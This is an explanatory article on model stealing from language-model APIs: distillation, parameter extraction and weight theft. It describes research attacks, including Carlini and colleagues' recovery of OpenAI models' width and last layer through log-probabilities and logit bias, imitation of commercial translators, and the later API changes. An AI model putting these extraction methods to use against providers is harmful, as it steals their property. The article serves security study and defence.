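# How language-model APIs made model stealing a practical security problem

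## What a language-model API exposes and what can be stolen

Model stealing means obtaining a machine-learning model's weights, facts about its design, or its abilities without the owner's permission. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and anyone who has them all and knows the model's design can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access instead. Outsiders can only query these closed models, which their software does through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends text to the company's servers and receives the model's output, usually for a fee per token. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.

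This secrecy is incomplete, because every answer the company sells carries some information about the model behind it. A single answer is of little use to a thief, but a thief who collects millions of them can train a rival model on them.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a programmer's editor asks a hosted model to complete a line of code. The format of such a request appears in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's APIs. The request names a model, includes the conversation so far and may add settings. The company's servers split the text into tokens, and the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

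pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only three possible tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 67%, 24% and 9%. The server draws one token at random in those proportions, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. The loop ends when the model writes a stop marker or reaches a length limit, and the text goes back to the programmer with a count of tokens for the bill.

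Text shows only which token was drawn at each step. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, which reveal much more. In the example they are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between them are exactly 1, the same as the gaps between the original logits, because taking the logarithm of the formula above subtracts the same constant from every logit. A customer who sees log-probabilities therefore knows the logits of the tokens the API lists, except for one unknown constant shared by all of them.

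Providers keep that list short. In 2023, OpenAI's developer tutorial *Using logprobs* gave a limit of the five most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI now allows up to 20, though support varies by model. Other providers have generally moved towards exposing less. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), log-probabilities were widely available early on, but many providers later restricted them because of the risk of extraction.

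Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that comes before the answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that traces "really are just text" that the model writes into a scratchpad as part of its response, and that software then separates from the final answer. Providers guard these traces. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, customers pay for reasoning tokens but can see only a summary, and only on request. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes similar rules. A second model writes the summary, no setting returns the raw trace, and customers pay for the full length of the hidden text. When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning models in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the trace. The developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other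 models to train on its reasoning work. He disliked the decision because it left developers unable to see how the model had handled their prompts.

How much an API exposes is a design choice that varies by company and model. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists text, log-probabilities, embeddings (numbers that represent a passage's meaning) and response times among the things an outsider may be able to observe.

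### From published weights to paid access

In 2019 OpenAI built GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, and worried that criminals might use it for phishing emails. It released the model in stages, saw no significant misuse, and then published the full weights, according to its comment to a US government agency (OpenAI, 2024). A year later, it offered GPT-3 only through an API.

OpenAI (2020) described its new API as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface and gave three reasons for not publishing the weights, none of which was protection against copying. First, sales would help pay for research. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that few outsiders could have used the weights. Third, OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the model, which would be impossible once the weights were public.

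Three years later, OpenAI was keeping details of the design secret as well as the weights. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) identifies GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and briefly outlines its training. It omits the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used in training and the construction of the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Withholding the size made it worth stealing, because an outsider who can work it out from the API learns something that competitors would like to know and cannot read in a paper.

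### Three ways to lose a model

A company that sells a coding model through an API can have it stolen in three ways, and the thief gets something different in each.

The most complete loss is weight theft, in which someone copies the weight files from the company's machines or gets them from an employee. The thief then has the model itself, with the same skills and bugs, and can run it where the company can neither monitor its use nor cut off access. OpenAI reported that it and Microsoft had found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations. If those hackers had held the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model and often remove its safeguards. The remaining obstacles are mostly practical. The thief still needs enough specialised hardware and engineers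 who can run a very large model efficiently, and lacks the data and methods that will go into the company's next version. This kind of theft doesn't require an API, since the files would be just as valuable at a company with no customers.

In parameter extraction, by contrast, the thief is a customer who uses the model's answers to work out some of its actual weights, or a dimension such as the width of a layer. The result may be exact, but it is only a fragment of the model, and one layer of a coding model can't write code on its own.

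An attacker cannot determine a model's full set of weights from its answers alone. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explain why in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, for networks built from a common type of artificial neuron that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones. Doubling all the numbers feeding into such a neuron and halving all the numbers leading out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, as does swapping two neurons in the same layer. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore fit any set of answers, and the most an attacker can hope to recover is a functionally equivalent network, one that gives the same output as the original on every possible input.

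Even that can be out of reach. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that behave distinctively on only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, which an attacker has to find by chance. For a network of width 3k whose inputs can each take p values, the number of queries needed grows as pᵏ. With ordinary image pixels (p = 256) and k = 10, a network only 30 neurons wide would take on the order of 10²⁴ queries. This is a constructed worst case, and real networks may be far easier to copy. For language models, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, judge complete recovery impractical once a model has billions of weights. They add that partial recovery can still help with targeted attacks or give a competitor an advantage.

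The third loss is imitation: a rival buys answers from the coding company and trains its own model on them. Researchers call the general technique distillation, with a student model learning from the outputs of a teacher. In the usual version for language models, the rival collects prompts x₁, x₂ and so on, records the teacher's responses y₁, y₂ and so on, and adjusts the student M to make the total mismatch

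Σᵢ L(M(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where L measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's. Nothing about this is improper in itself. Companies distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones all the time, and OpenAI even lets customers store outputs for a distillation product of its own. Providers speak of a distillation attack when someone does it without permission.

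The rival in this case ends up with a complete working model that it can sell, without learning any of the original's weights. It usually needs a decent model to start from and the computing power to train it. The student model may be weak on tasks the collected prompts did not cover, and it may lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that systems trained this way can gain capabilities without the protections against uses such as cyberattacks. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it sells closed models, but the warning is plausible, because a student trained on thousands of working programs and no refusals has little from which to learn when to refuse.

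### Fidelity and accuracy

A copy of a model can be good in two senses, which Jagielski and colleagues call fidelity and accuracy. Fidelity is the probability that the copy gives the same output as the original. Accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the correct output on the tasks the copier cares about, whatever the original would output.

Suppose a company's model answers 80 of 100 short questions correctly, each asking what a given program will print. One copy gives the same answer as the model every time, including the 20 wrong ones, so it has 100% fidelity and 80% accuracy. Another copy gets 90 right, including 75 of the 80 that the original got right. It agrees with the original on those 75 and may give the same wrong answer on up to five others, so its fidelity is between 75% and 80%. The second copy is a less faithful replica than the first, but it is a better product because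 it answers more questions correctly.

A security researcher often wants a replica of the model. Jagielski and colleagues describe attackers who steal a model as reconnaissance for a later attack on the original. They might search the copy for inputs that make it fail and then try those inputs on the real service, or use the copy to test whether a particular record was in the training data. Both work better if the copy shares the original's quirks. A competitor wants code that runs, so it gains nothing from reproducing the original's mistakes. Accuracy is therefore an easier target than a faithful replica, because the copier can ignore or correct those mistakes.

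Political complaints about copying are also usually about accuracy. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that distillation campaigns let foreign actors release models that "appear to match" American capabilities at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Such a model can still disagree with the American original on a large share of prompts.

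High fidelity is hard to reach even when the copier has the original's full training data and training settings. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study that provided both, and the best copy reached a fidelity of 93.4%. Fidelity is harder to measure for language models, because random sampling of tokens means that the same model may answer the same prompt differently. Researchers have to compare probabilities or score how similar two texts are, and the result depends on which method they choose.

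### Who is attacking, and with what

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget. Two attackers could send identical requests to the coding company but have very different threat models. A doctoral student might want only to determine and verify the width of one hidden layer, using an ordinary account that returns log-probabilities, published papers about similar models and a small grant. A rival company might want a coding model to sell. It needs only plain-text output, already has engineers and a model to train, and can spend up to the amount it saves by not doing the work itself.

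If the coding company stopped returning log-probabilities, it might end the student's project, but the rival could keep training on text. Libon and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can judge whether a defence against distillation works without first specifying whom it is meant to stop. They propose specifying how many calls the attacker can make, how many distinct prompts the attacker has, and everything the API accepts and returns. They count prompts separately from calls because good prompts are costly to produce at scale, and an attacker who runs short can still send the same ones again.

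Researchers were copying small models through online prediction services by 2016, and weight files could be stolen before anyone sold access to GPT-3. Language-model APIs may have changed the problem in three ways. First, an image classifier returns a label or a few probabilities, whereas a language model can return a page of worked code that is ready to go into another model's training set. Second, a single interface now covers programming, law, arithmetic and most other things that people do in writing. Third, a copy of a commercial language model might be worth enough for a company to deliberately pay for one.

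## Experiments on small models and early services

The earliest of these experiments appeared in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), where Lowd and Meek studied a spammer who doesn't know how a filter works but can send messages to a test account behind it and see which ones arrive. Their filters were linear classifiers, which give each word a weight, add up the weights of the words in a message, and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer learns only whether the filter blocked each test message, but can gradually work out which words matter by adding or removing words and seeing when the result changes.

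Lowd and Meek simulated this with filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer tried to get one piece of spam through while changing as few words as possible. When it could choose from 23,000 English words, the median run took 261,000 test messages against one kind of filter and 119,000 against another. Using only the 1,000 most common words reduced the medians to 25,000 and 10,000. More than half the time, the disguised message needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible disguise. These figures exclude the runs that could not begin because the spammer found no word that changed the filter's classification, which were 16% for one filter and 28% for the other.

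A spammer could evade the filter without copying it. Lowd and Meek proved that, when features are either present or absent, determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. A spammer can still efficiently find a version of the message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The paper describes an early example of probing a model to prepare for a later attack.

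### Copying a model by solving equations

A decade later, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a service called BigML let customers upload data, train a model on it and pay for predictions. BigML and Google also let a model's owner charge other people to use it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked whether a paying user could copy a model hosted on these services. Whether this was possible depended largely on the confidence values, usually probabilities, that the services returned with each prediction.

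A model with two inputs is enough to see why. Suppose a lender scores applicants on two features, x₁ and x₂, with the formula

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

An outsider who knows the form of the model but not the numbers w₁, w₂ and b needs only three scores to find them. If an applicant with both features at 0 scores −1, then b is −1. If raising x₁ to 1 brings the score to 1, then w₁ is 2. If raising x₂ to 1 instead brings it to −0.5, then w₂ is 0.5. The outsider now has the whole model and can score any applicant. Any three applicants work as long as their points don't all lie on one line. The number of scores needed doesn't depend on how many records the lender used to train the model.

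Services often returned a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), instead of the score s. An outsider could still recover the score by computing ln(p/(1 − p)). In the example, the three probabilities are about 26.9%, 73.1% and 37.8%. If the lender rounded them to whole percentages, the outsider would get weights of 1.99 and 0.51, which are slightly wrong but still usable. A yes-or-no answer reveals much less, since it shows only which side of the threshold an applicant is on.

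With d features there are d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 exact answers are enough to find them. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on Amazon's machine-learning service with a model that reads handwritten digits from 64 pixel values. The model had 65 unknowns for each of the ten digits, or 650 in total, and copying it took 650 queries and 70 seconds and cost seven cents. Copying a model that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents, partly because the researchers first had to work out how Amazon transformed the inputs.

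BigML's models were decision trees, which sort each case through a series of questions and can't be recovered by solving equations. The attack instead used the confidence value as a rough label for the path each case took through the tree. Extracting the full structure of a tree that judged credit risk took 1,150 queries, and extracting another, built on a survey about steak, took 4,013. All four copies matched the originals on every input tested.

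The researchers had trained these models themselves, in their own accounts, so they took nothing from anyone else. But they identified a commercial motive for theft, since anyone who expected to buy more than 1,150 predictions from the credit model would save money by copying it first. They also tested the obvious remedy of returning only the predicted label. An exact attack on simple two-way models then took about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times the 41 needed with confidence values but still a small number.

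Small neural networks were harder to copy because their equations can't be solved directly, and a search for a solution can settle on a wrong answer. Even so, a copy built from 11,125 queries to a network with 2,225 unknown parameters agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

### Recovering neural networks almost exactly

Other researchers wanted to close that last gap. They aimed for a functionally equivalent network, the most that outputs alone can reveal, and concentrated on networks built from the signal-blocking neurons described earlier, called rectified linear units (ReLUs). With one hidden layer of h such neurons, the network computes

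f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

where Aᵢ holds the weights leading into neuron i and wᵢ is the weight leading out. As long as no neuron switches on or off, this is just a linear model. When neuron i does switch, the slope of the output changes abruptly by wᵢAᵢ, up to a sign. The kinks in the network's output therefore give away its weights, one neuron at a time.

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues proved that an attacker can recover a network with one hidden layer if the service explains its predictions by reporting the slope, meaning how strongly each input affected the result. The number of queries needed grows roughly as h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. People were calling for explanations because companies kept their models secret, but explanations of this kind could reveal the models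 themselves.

Jagielski and colleagues removed the need for explanations by estimating slopes from small differences between ordinary outputs. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov then treated the network like a cipher and its weights like the key. They pointed out that cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand attackers who can choose the inputs, whereas nobody designs neural networks with such attackers in mind. Their method also worked on networks with several hidden layers.

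On a digit-reading network with about 100,000 weights, the method of Jagielski and colleagues used about 1.2 million queries and left a worst-case output error of more than 30. The 2020 method used about 3 million queries, took less than an hour, and brought the worst-case error below one ten-millionth, making the copy perfect for practical purposes. However, the attacker had to know the network's architecture and be able to submit any numbers as input and see complete outputs computed to 64-bit precision.

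A commercial language model meets almost none of these conditions. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, who recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models by a different route, give five reasons why the earlier methods don't scale:

- Language models take tokens as input. A pixel can be made very slightly brighter, but there is no word very slightly different from "cat", so an attacker can't measure slopes in the same way.
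- They use activation functions other than ReLU, and a smooth function has no kinks to find.
- They contain components that the earlier methods can't handle, such as attention, which lets a model combine information from different parts of a text.
- They are orders of magnitude larger than any network that researchers had extracted.
- Their APIs return numbers of limited precision, which can blur the small differences that the methods rely on.

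Even if the other four problems were solved, size would be a serious obstacle. The 2020 attack used about 30 queries for every weight in the digit-reading network. At that rate, stealing a model with a billion weights would take 30 billion queries.

Cryptographers have kept working on these five obstacles. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) cites papers on extracting attention models, on other activation functions, and on networks that reveal only labels or rounded outputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026), as its title indicates, addresses the requirement that the attacker know the model's design. The five obstacles are therefore best read as limits of the methods that existed in 2024, and some may not last. But overcoming each one separately is still far from overcoming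 all of them at once in a model with billions of weights.

### Copying language systems by training on their answers

Imitation avoids these difficulties because the copier doesn't try to recover the weights. Jagielski and colleagues tested it on an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. They used the classifier to label 1.3 million public images and trained their own model on the results. The original classifier put the right label among its top five guesses 97.2% of the time, and a model trained on the public labels did so 93.7% of the time. The copy reached 94.3%, which closed only about a sixth of the gap between them.

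Language models turned out to be more promising targets for copying. In 2018 Google published BERT, a model trained on large amounts of ordinary text, which developers adapted to particular tasks with fairly small sets of examples. A copier could start from BERT too. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) trained four such models to stand in for commercial services, then copied them without using any of their training data. Some queries used passages from Wikipedia and, for tasks that required questions, added questions made of random words from the passage. Other queries consisted entirely of random words.

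| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original | Copy from Wikipedia text | Copy from random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 76.3% |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| Answer yes or no from a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | 66.8% | training failed |
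| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | 72.7% | not reported |

The scores for finding an answer are F1 scores, which measure how much the chosen words overlap with the correct ones. The costs are mostly estimates based on Google's prices for similar services.

Surprisingly, a copy trained only on random strings of words could judge real film reviews almost as well as the original. This was largely because the copy began as BERT, which already had a good representation of English and needed only to learn the task. When Krishna and colleagues started instead from a question-answering model without BERT's general training, the copy trained on Wikipedia queries scored only 58.9 on the passage task, compared with 86.1 for the copy that began as BERT. Hiding the victim model's probabilities hardly protected it. On the review task, the copy's accuracy fell from 91.4% to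 91.3% when it was trained only on labels.

The copies were useful as products, but they did not fully reproduce the originals' behavior. The passage-reading copy had trained on nonsense questions built from Wikipedia, yet on questions of the same kind its answers had an overlap score of only 59.2 with the original's.

The next experiment used paid services, but Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, first practised on their own translation models. A copy with a different architecture from the original, trained on text from a different field, had a BLEU score of 33.8, compared with 34.6 for the original. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Given the same sentences, a copy also learned faster from the original model's translations than the original had learned from human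 translations, probably because machine translations are simpler and more regular.

They then collected German translations of about 4.5 million English sentences from Google, Bing and Systran, receiving only text, without probabilities. On a standard test of news articles, Google scored 32.0 and its copy 31.5, Bing 32.9 and its copy 32.4, and Systran 27.8 and its copy 27.6. The copies also stayed within 0.9 points of the originals on transcripts of TED talks, so they had learned to translate more than news.

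Wallace and colleagues estimated that the English side of this data would cost about $12,800 to translate at Google's official prices, or $6,000 with a Bing subscription. Collecting the translations from a free public demo might cost as little as $10 in computer time. None of these figures includes training the copy. The copies could also help an attacker fool the original systems. Inputs designed to make a copy mistranslate fooled Google's system about twice as often as inputs designed against a model trained on public data. The researchers reported their findings to all three companies and deleted the copies.

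### Was the concern speculative?

A company launching a language-model API in 2020 could have found three reasons, each with some merit, not to worry about model stealing. Many of the stolen models were cheap to rebuild, the most precise methods didn't scale, and there was little public evidence that companies were stealing each other's models.

Most of the experiments showed that models could be copied but not that copying them was worthwhile, because the models had little value. The income model that Tramèr and colleagues copied from Amazon was trained on a public dataset of 48,842 records, so a thief could have downloaded the data and trained an equivalent model. The digit-reading networks were no more valuable, and Krishna and colleagues built their victim models from a public model and public data.

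Wallace and colleagues put the investment behind commercial translation systems at up to millions of dollars. Their clearest evidence that such systems can be copied is a smaller test on Nepali, for which good training data was scarce. Google's Nepali-to-English system scored 22.1, the copy 22.0, and the best public system only 15.1. A competitor could match Google with about two million Nepali sentences and Google's translations of them, but could not have come close by relying on published work.

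The objection about scale holds for recovering weights but not for imitation, which needed only text and had already worked on three commercial systems. These experiments didn't test whether imitation could copy a wide range of abilities. Each copy did one task, or translated in one direction between two languages. A general-purpose model like GPT-3 could attempt thousands of tasks, and nobody could infer from a German translator how many answers it would take to copy them all, or whether a smaller model could learn them.

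The attackers in these experiments were researchers, several of them at Google, which had its own models to protect. There were no known cases of real theft, but that was weak evidence that nobody was doing it. A company that trained on a rival's translations would have good reason to keep quiet. The rival might never notice, and many public translation demos at the time didn't even limit the number of queries.

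Wallace and colleagues cited one commercial precedent. In 2011, Google accused Microsoft's Bing of using browser toolbars to copy its search results, which Microsoft denied, according to the title of Google's post. Copying search results is quite different from training a rival language model, but Google was already accusing a competitor of using its outputs to improve a product.

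## Authorised tests on commercial language models

Carlini and colleagues attacked language models from the output end, whereas earlier attempts to recover weights started at a network's input and had to work through every complicated component in turn. A language model's last layer is usually a single matrix multiplication, however complicated the rest of the model is, and in late 2023 two ordinary features of OpenAI's API exposed enough information to reconstruct it. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of two of its models for less than $20 and worked out the width of three others. They describe this as the first theft of any precise information about a deployed transformer.

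### Why the last layer leaks

Before a language model chooses a token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of that list is the model's width, or hidden dimension. LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, has a width of 8,192, but it needs a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The last layer turns the short list into the long one:

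z = Wg

Here g is the hidden vector, z is the list of logits, and W is the last layer, a grid of weights with one row for each token and one column for each number in g.

Making the list longer adds no information to it. Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, and call the two hidden numbers a and b. Each token's logit is a fixed combination of a and b, and the weights in the last layer determine which combination. Three prompts might give these results:

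| Token | Its logit | Prompt A (a = 3, b = 1) | Prompt B (a = 1, b = 2) | Prompt C (a = 4, b = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | a + b | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | a − b | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2a + b | 7 | 4 | 11 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that the list for prompt C is the sum of the other two. Other prompts would give less simple numbers, but every list this model can produce is some multiple of list A plus some multiple of list B. Lists of five numbers could in general point anywhere in a five-dimensional space, but this model's lists all lie on one plane. Further lists add no new direction, so there are only two independent directions, and that number is the model's width.

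The same argument works at any size. If the logits from n prompts are the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = WG, where the columns of G are the n hidden vectors. W has d columns, where d is the model's width, so the rank of Q (its number of independent directions) cannot exceed d, however many prompts or tokens there are. The rank equals d unless the hidden vectors or the weights miss a direction, which is very unlikely in a large model. Log-probabilities reveal the width in much the same way, because they differ from the logits only by one constant per prompt.

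Real models round their numbers, which pushes each list slightly off the plane. The true directions can still be identified because the outputs vary far more along them than rounding can explain. Carlini and colleagues checked this on six open models whose widths were public. Their estimates were exact for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-65B, and off by at most one for five of the six models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, where they estimated 757. The researchers then looked inside the model and found that it used only 757 directions at its usual precision.

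The plane also reveals most of the last layer. In the example, the two columns of W are (1, 0, 1, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1, 1), and list A is three times the first column plus the second. Someone who has lists A and B therefore has two mixtures of the columns, but doesn't know the proportions. They can't work out the proportions from the outputs, because a model with remixed columns would give identical answers if its earlier layers compensated for the change. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where a neuron's incoming weights doubled while its outgoing weights halved. Carlini and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is unavoidable in all the common transformer designs. When they say they recovered a last layer, they mean up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

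This approach avoids most of the obstacles that had stopped earlier methods, because it needs no tiny changes to the input and can ignore everything before the last layer. The remaining practical obstacle was that no commercial API returns the full list of logits, and OpenAI listed log-probabilities for only five tokens at a time. But OpenAI and Google also offered a logit bias setting that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to stop a chatbot from using a particular word. Together, log-probabilities and logit bias revealed far more of the model's scores than either did alone. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, and Carlini and colleagues say its models were therefore not vulnerable.

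### What the tests recovered

Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI. They tested five OpenAI models, the only commercial models they had advance permission to attack. Carlini and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
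| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. For ada and babbage, the researchers also compared the recovered layers with the real ones. After they corrected for the unknown mixing, the typical error per weight was between 0.0005 and 0.0007, whereas random weights gave about 0.02 in their tests on open models.

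Ada and babbage were small GPT-3 models that OpenAI had retired by the time the paper appeared, so publishing their widths did little harm. The gpt-3.5-turbo models were still in use, and OpenAI asked the researchers to keep their widths secret. The researchers also chose not to extract the last layers of the three newer models, to protect the weights. The figures of $2,000 and $8,000 were projected from the models' size and the cost of the smaller attacks.

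The tests cost little but required many queries. Finding the width of ada took up to 2 million queries, and finding the width of either gpt-3.5-turbo model took up to 40 million. The researchers estimated that recovering a whole gpt-3.5-turbo layer could take up to 400 million. A rival company could easily afford this but would have more trouble sending that many queries unnoticed.

After OpenAI had confirmed the results, the researchers deleted all the data from the attack. They also developed a way to tell from a model's outputs which of two common methods it uses to rescale the hidden vector before the last layer. Ada and babbage both appeared to use a method called LayerNorm, but the researchers could not check GPT-3.5 because they had already deleted its log-probabilities.

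### How much of the model this is

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA-65B, it contains 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is roughly 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. An attacker who recovered this layer from outputs would still not know how its dimensions were mixed. Specifying that mixing takes 8,192 × 8,192 numbers, or about 67 million, so the attacker would be missing about a quarter of the information in the layer.

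Carlini and colleagues asked whether anyone could extend the attack to the whole model and answered "Probably not". The argument about flat planes works only for a linear step, meaning one that multiplies and adds, but the step just before the last layer is nonlinear. The researchers knew of no other way to reach the second-to-last layer, though they hoped someone would find a new kind of attack.

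Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer. They suggest that it might help with other attacks on the same model, but they didn't test this. The width is more informative because it usually rises with a model's total size. The doctoral student in the earlier example, who wanted to determine the width of one hidden layer, would consider the attack a complete success, but the rival company that wanted a coding model to sell would have gained almost nothing from it.

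The result mattered mainly because it changed what researchers thought possible. Carlini and colleagues say that most people, including themselves, had dismissed model extraction as impractical. Then a team recovered actual weights from a commercial service at its normal prices, and the service's owner checked them.

### A second team and a different conclusion

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo while OpenAI was keeping it out of another paper. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they describe the same weakness and say that an outsider could exploit it on gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from a slightly later version of the model and found between 4,600 and 4,650 independent directions in them.

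The researchers suspected that the measured width of 4,600 was too high. Corrupted outputs can add false directions but not remove real ones, so 504 of them would make a width of 4,096 appear to be 4,600. Since designers often choose powers of two, the researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096. Known models of that width mostly have around 7 billion parameters, so they guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used a similar number for each token. Its total could be much higher if it was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network at a time.

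The guess was reasonable, but model widths are not always powers of two. The width of babbage-002 is 1,536, and two of the LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. Without confirmation from OpenAI, the safest conclusion is that the width was at most about 4,650.

Finlayson and colleagues preferred to see the leak as a feature that customers could use to check up on providers. Each model's outputs lie in their own subspace, which works like a signature. In a test on a small open model, outputs from one saved version fitted that version's subspace but not those of the versions saved just before and after it. A customer could therefore detect an unannounced update, and an auditor could catch a company selling access to somebody else's open model in breach of its licence. A match would be strong evidence of copying, but the company could avoid one by retraining the model slightly, so the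 lack of a match would not prove innocence.

Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing a model's width would not help a competitor copy the last layer or improve its own model, so providers did not need to change their APIs. The two teams largely agreed about the immediate harm but differed over how much weight to give to attacks that nobody had yet invented. Carlini and colleagues worried that someone might extend the method, whereas Finlayson and colleagues pointed to what customers would lose if providers closed the leak.

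### How the APIs changed

Carlini and colleagues thought of the basic method for their model-stealing attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the APIs behind products like ChatGPT. They had a working version in November and notified the providers in December, including some whose services were not vulnerable to this attack. After a standard 90-day wait, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. These changes blocked the attack, or at least made it much more expensive. The researchers published their paper later in March.

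Some of OpenAI's customers discovered the change when their code stopped working. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a programmer explained that logit bias still influenced which tokens the model wrote but no longer affected the log-probabilities the API returned. The programmer had been using the two features together to see the probabilities of a chosen set of tokens, and asked for another way to do it. A user in a second thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, noticed the same change and added that the API could now return 20 log-probabilities instead of five.

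This did not make the attack impossible, because an attacker can still learn about the scores from logit bias alone, by watching which token the model chooses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this takes about ten times as many queries. At that rate, extracting babbage's last layer would still cost about $120, and extracting that of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would cost about $80,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimated a larger difference for their own version of the attack. For a model resembling gpt-3.5-turbo, it would cost about $500 with log-probabilities and more than $16,000 without them.

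Both teams thought that removing logit bias would stop the attack, but they were reluctant to recommend it because developers use the setting to block unwanted words and control the form of the output. Carlini and colleagues suggested letting developers list forbidden tokens instead. They also showed that a provider could disguise a model's width by adding false dimensions filled with random noise, and used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

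*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers no longer offer logit bias and reveal at most the log-probability of each token the model actually writes. It is hard to say how well these changes protect models in practice, because outsiders seldom test them on live services. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of hosted language model security and found that researchers had tested defences on commercial services less than half as often as attacks.

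### Results since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a comparable recovery of weights from a live commercial model since then. Later findings either concern smaller details or come from models the researchers ran themselves.

One of the smaller details is the number format that a model uses for its logits. This can be a 32-bit format or a coarser 16-bit one called BF16, in which values near 1 are about 0.008 apart. Converting logits to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same constant, so the wide spacing of BF16 values remains recognisable. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used this spacing to conclude that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while OpenAI's newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16.

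A customer could use this to notice that a provider had quietly switched to a cheaper way of running a model, but a thief would gain little from it. The researchers' longer account, *precision extraction*, says that they could not verify the findings independently. It also notes that the current frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer return log-probabilities, because returning them had caused other leaks.

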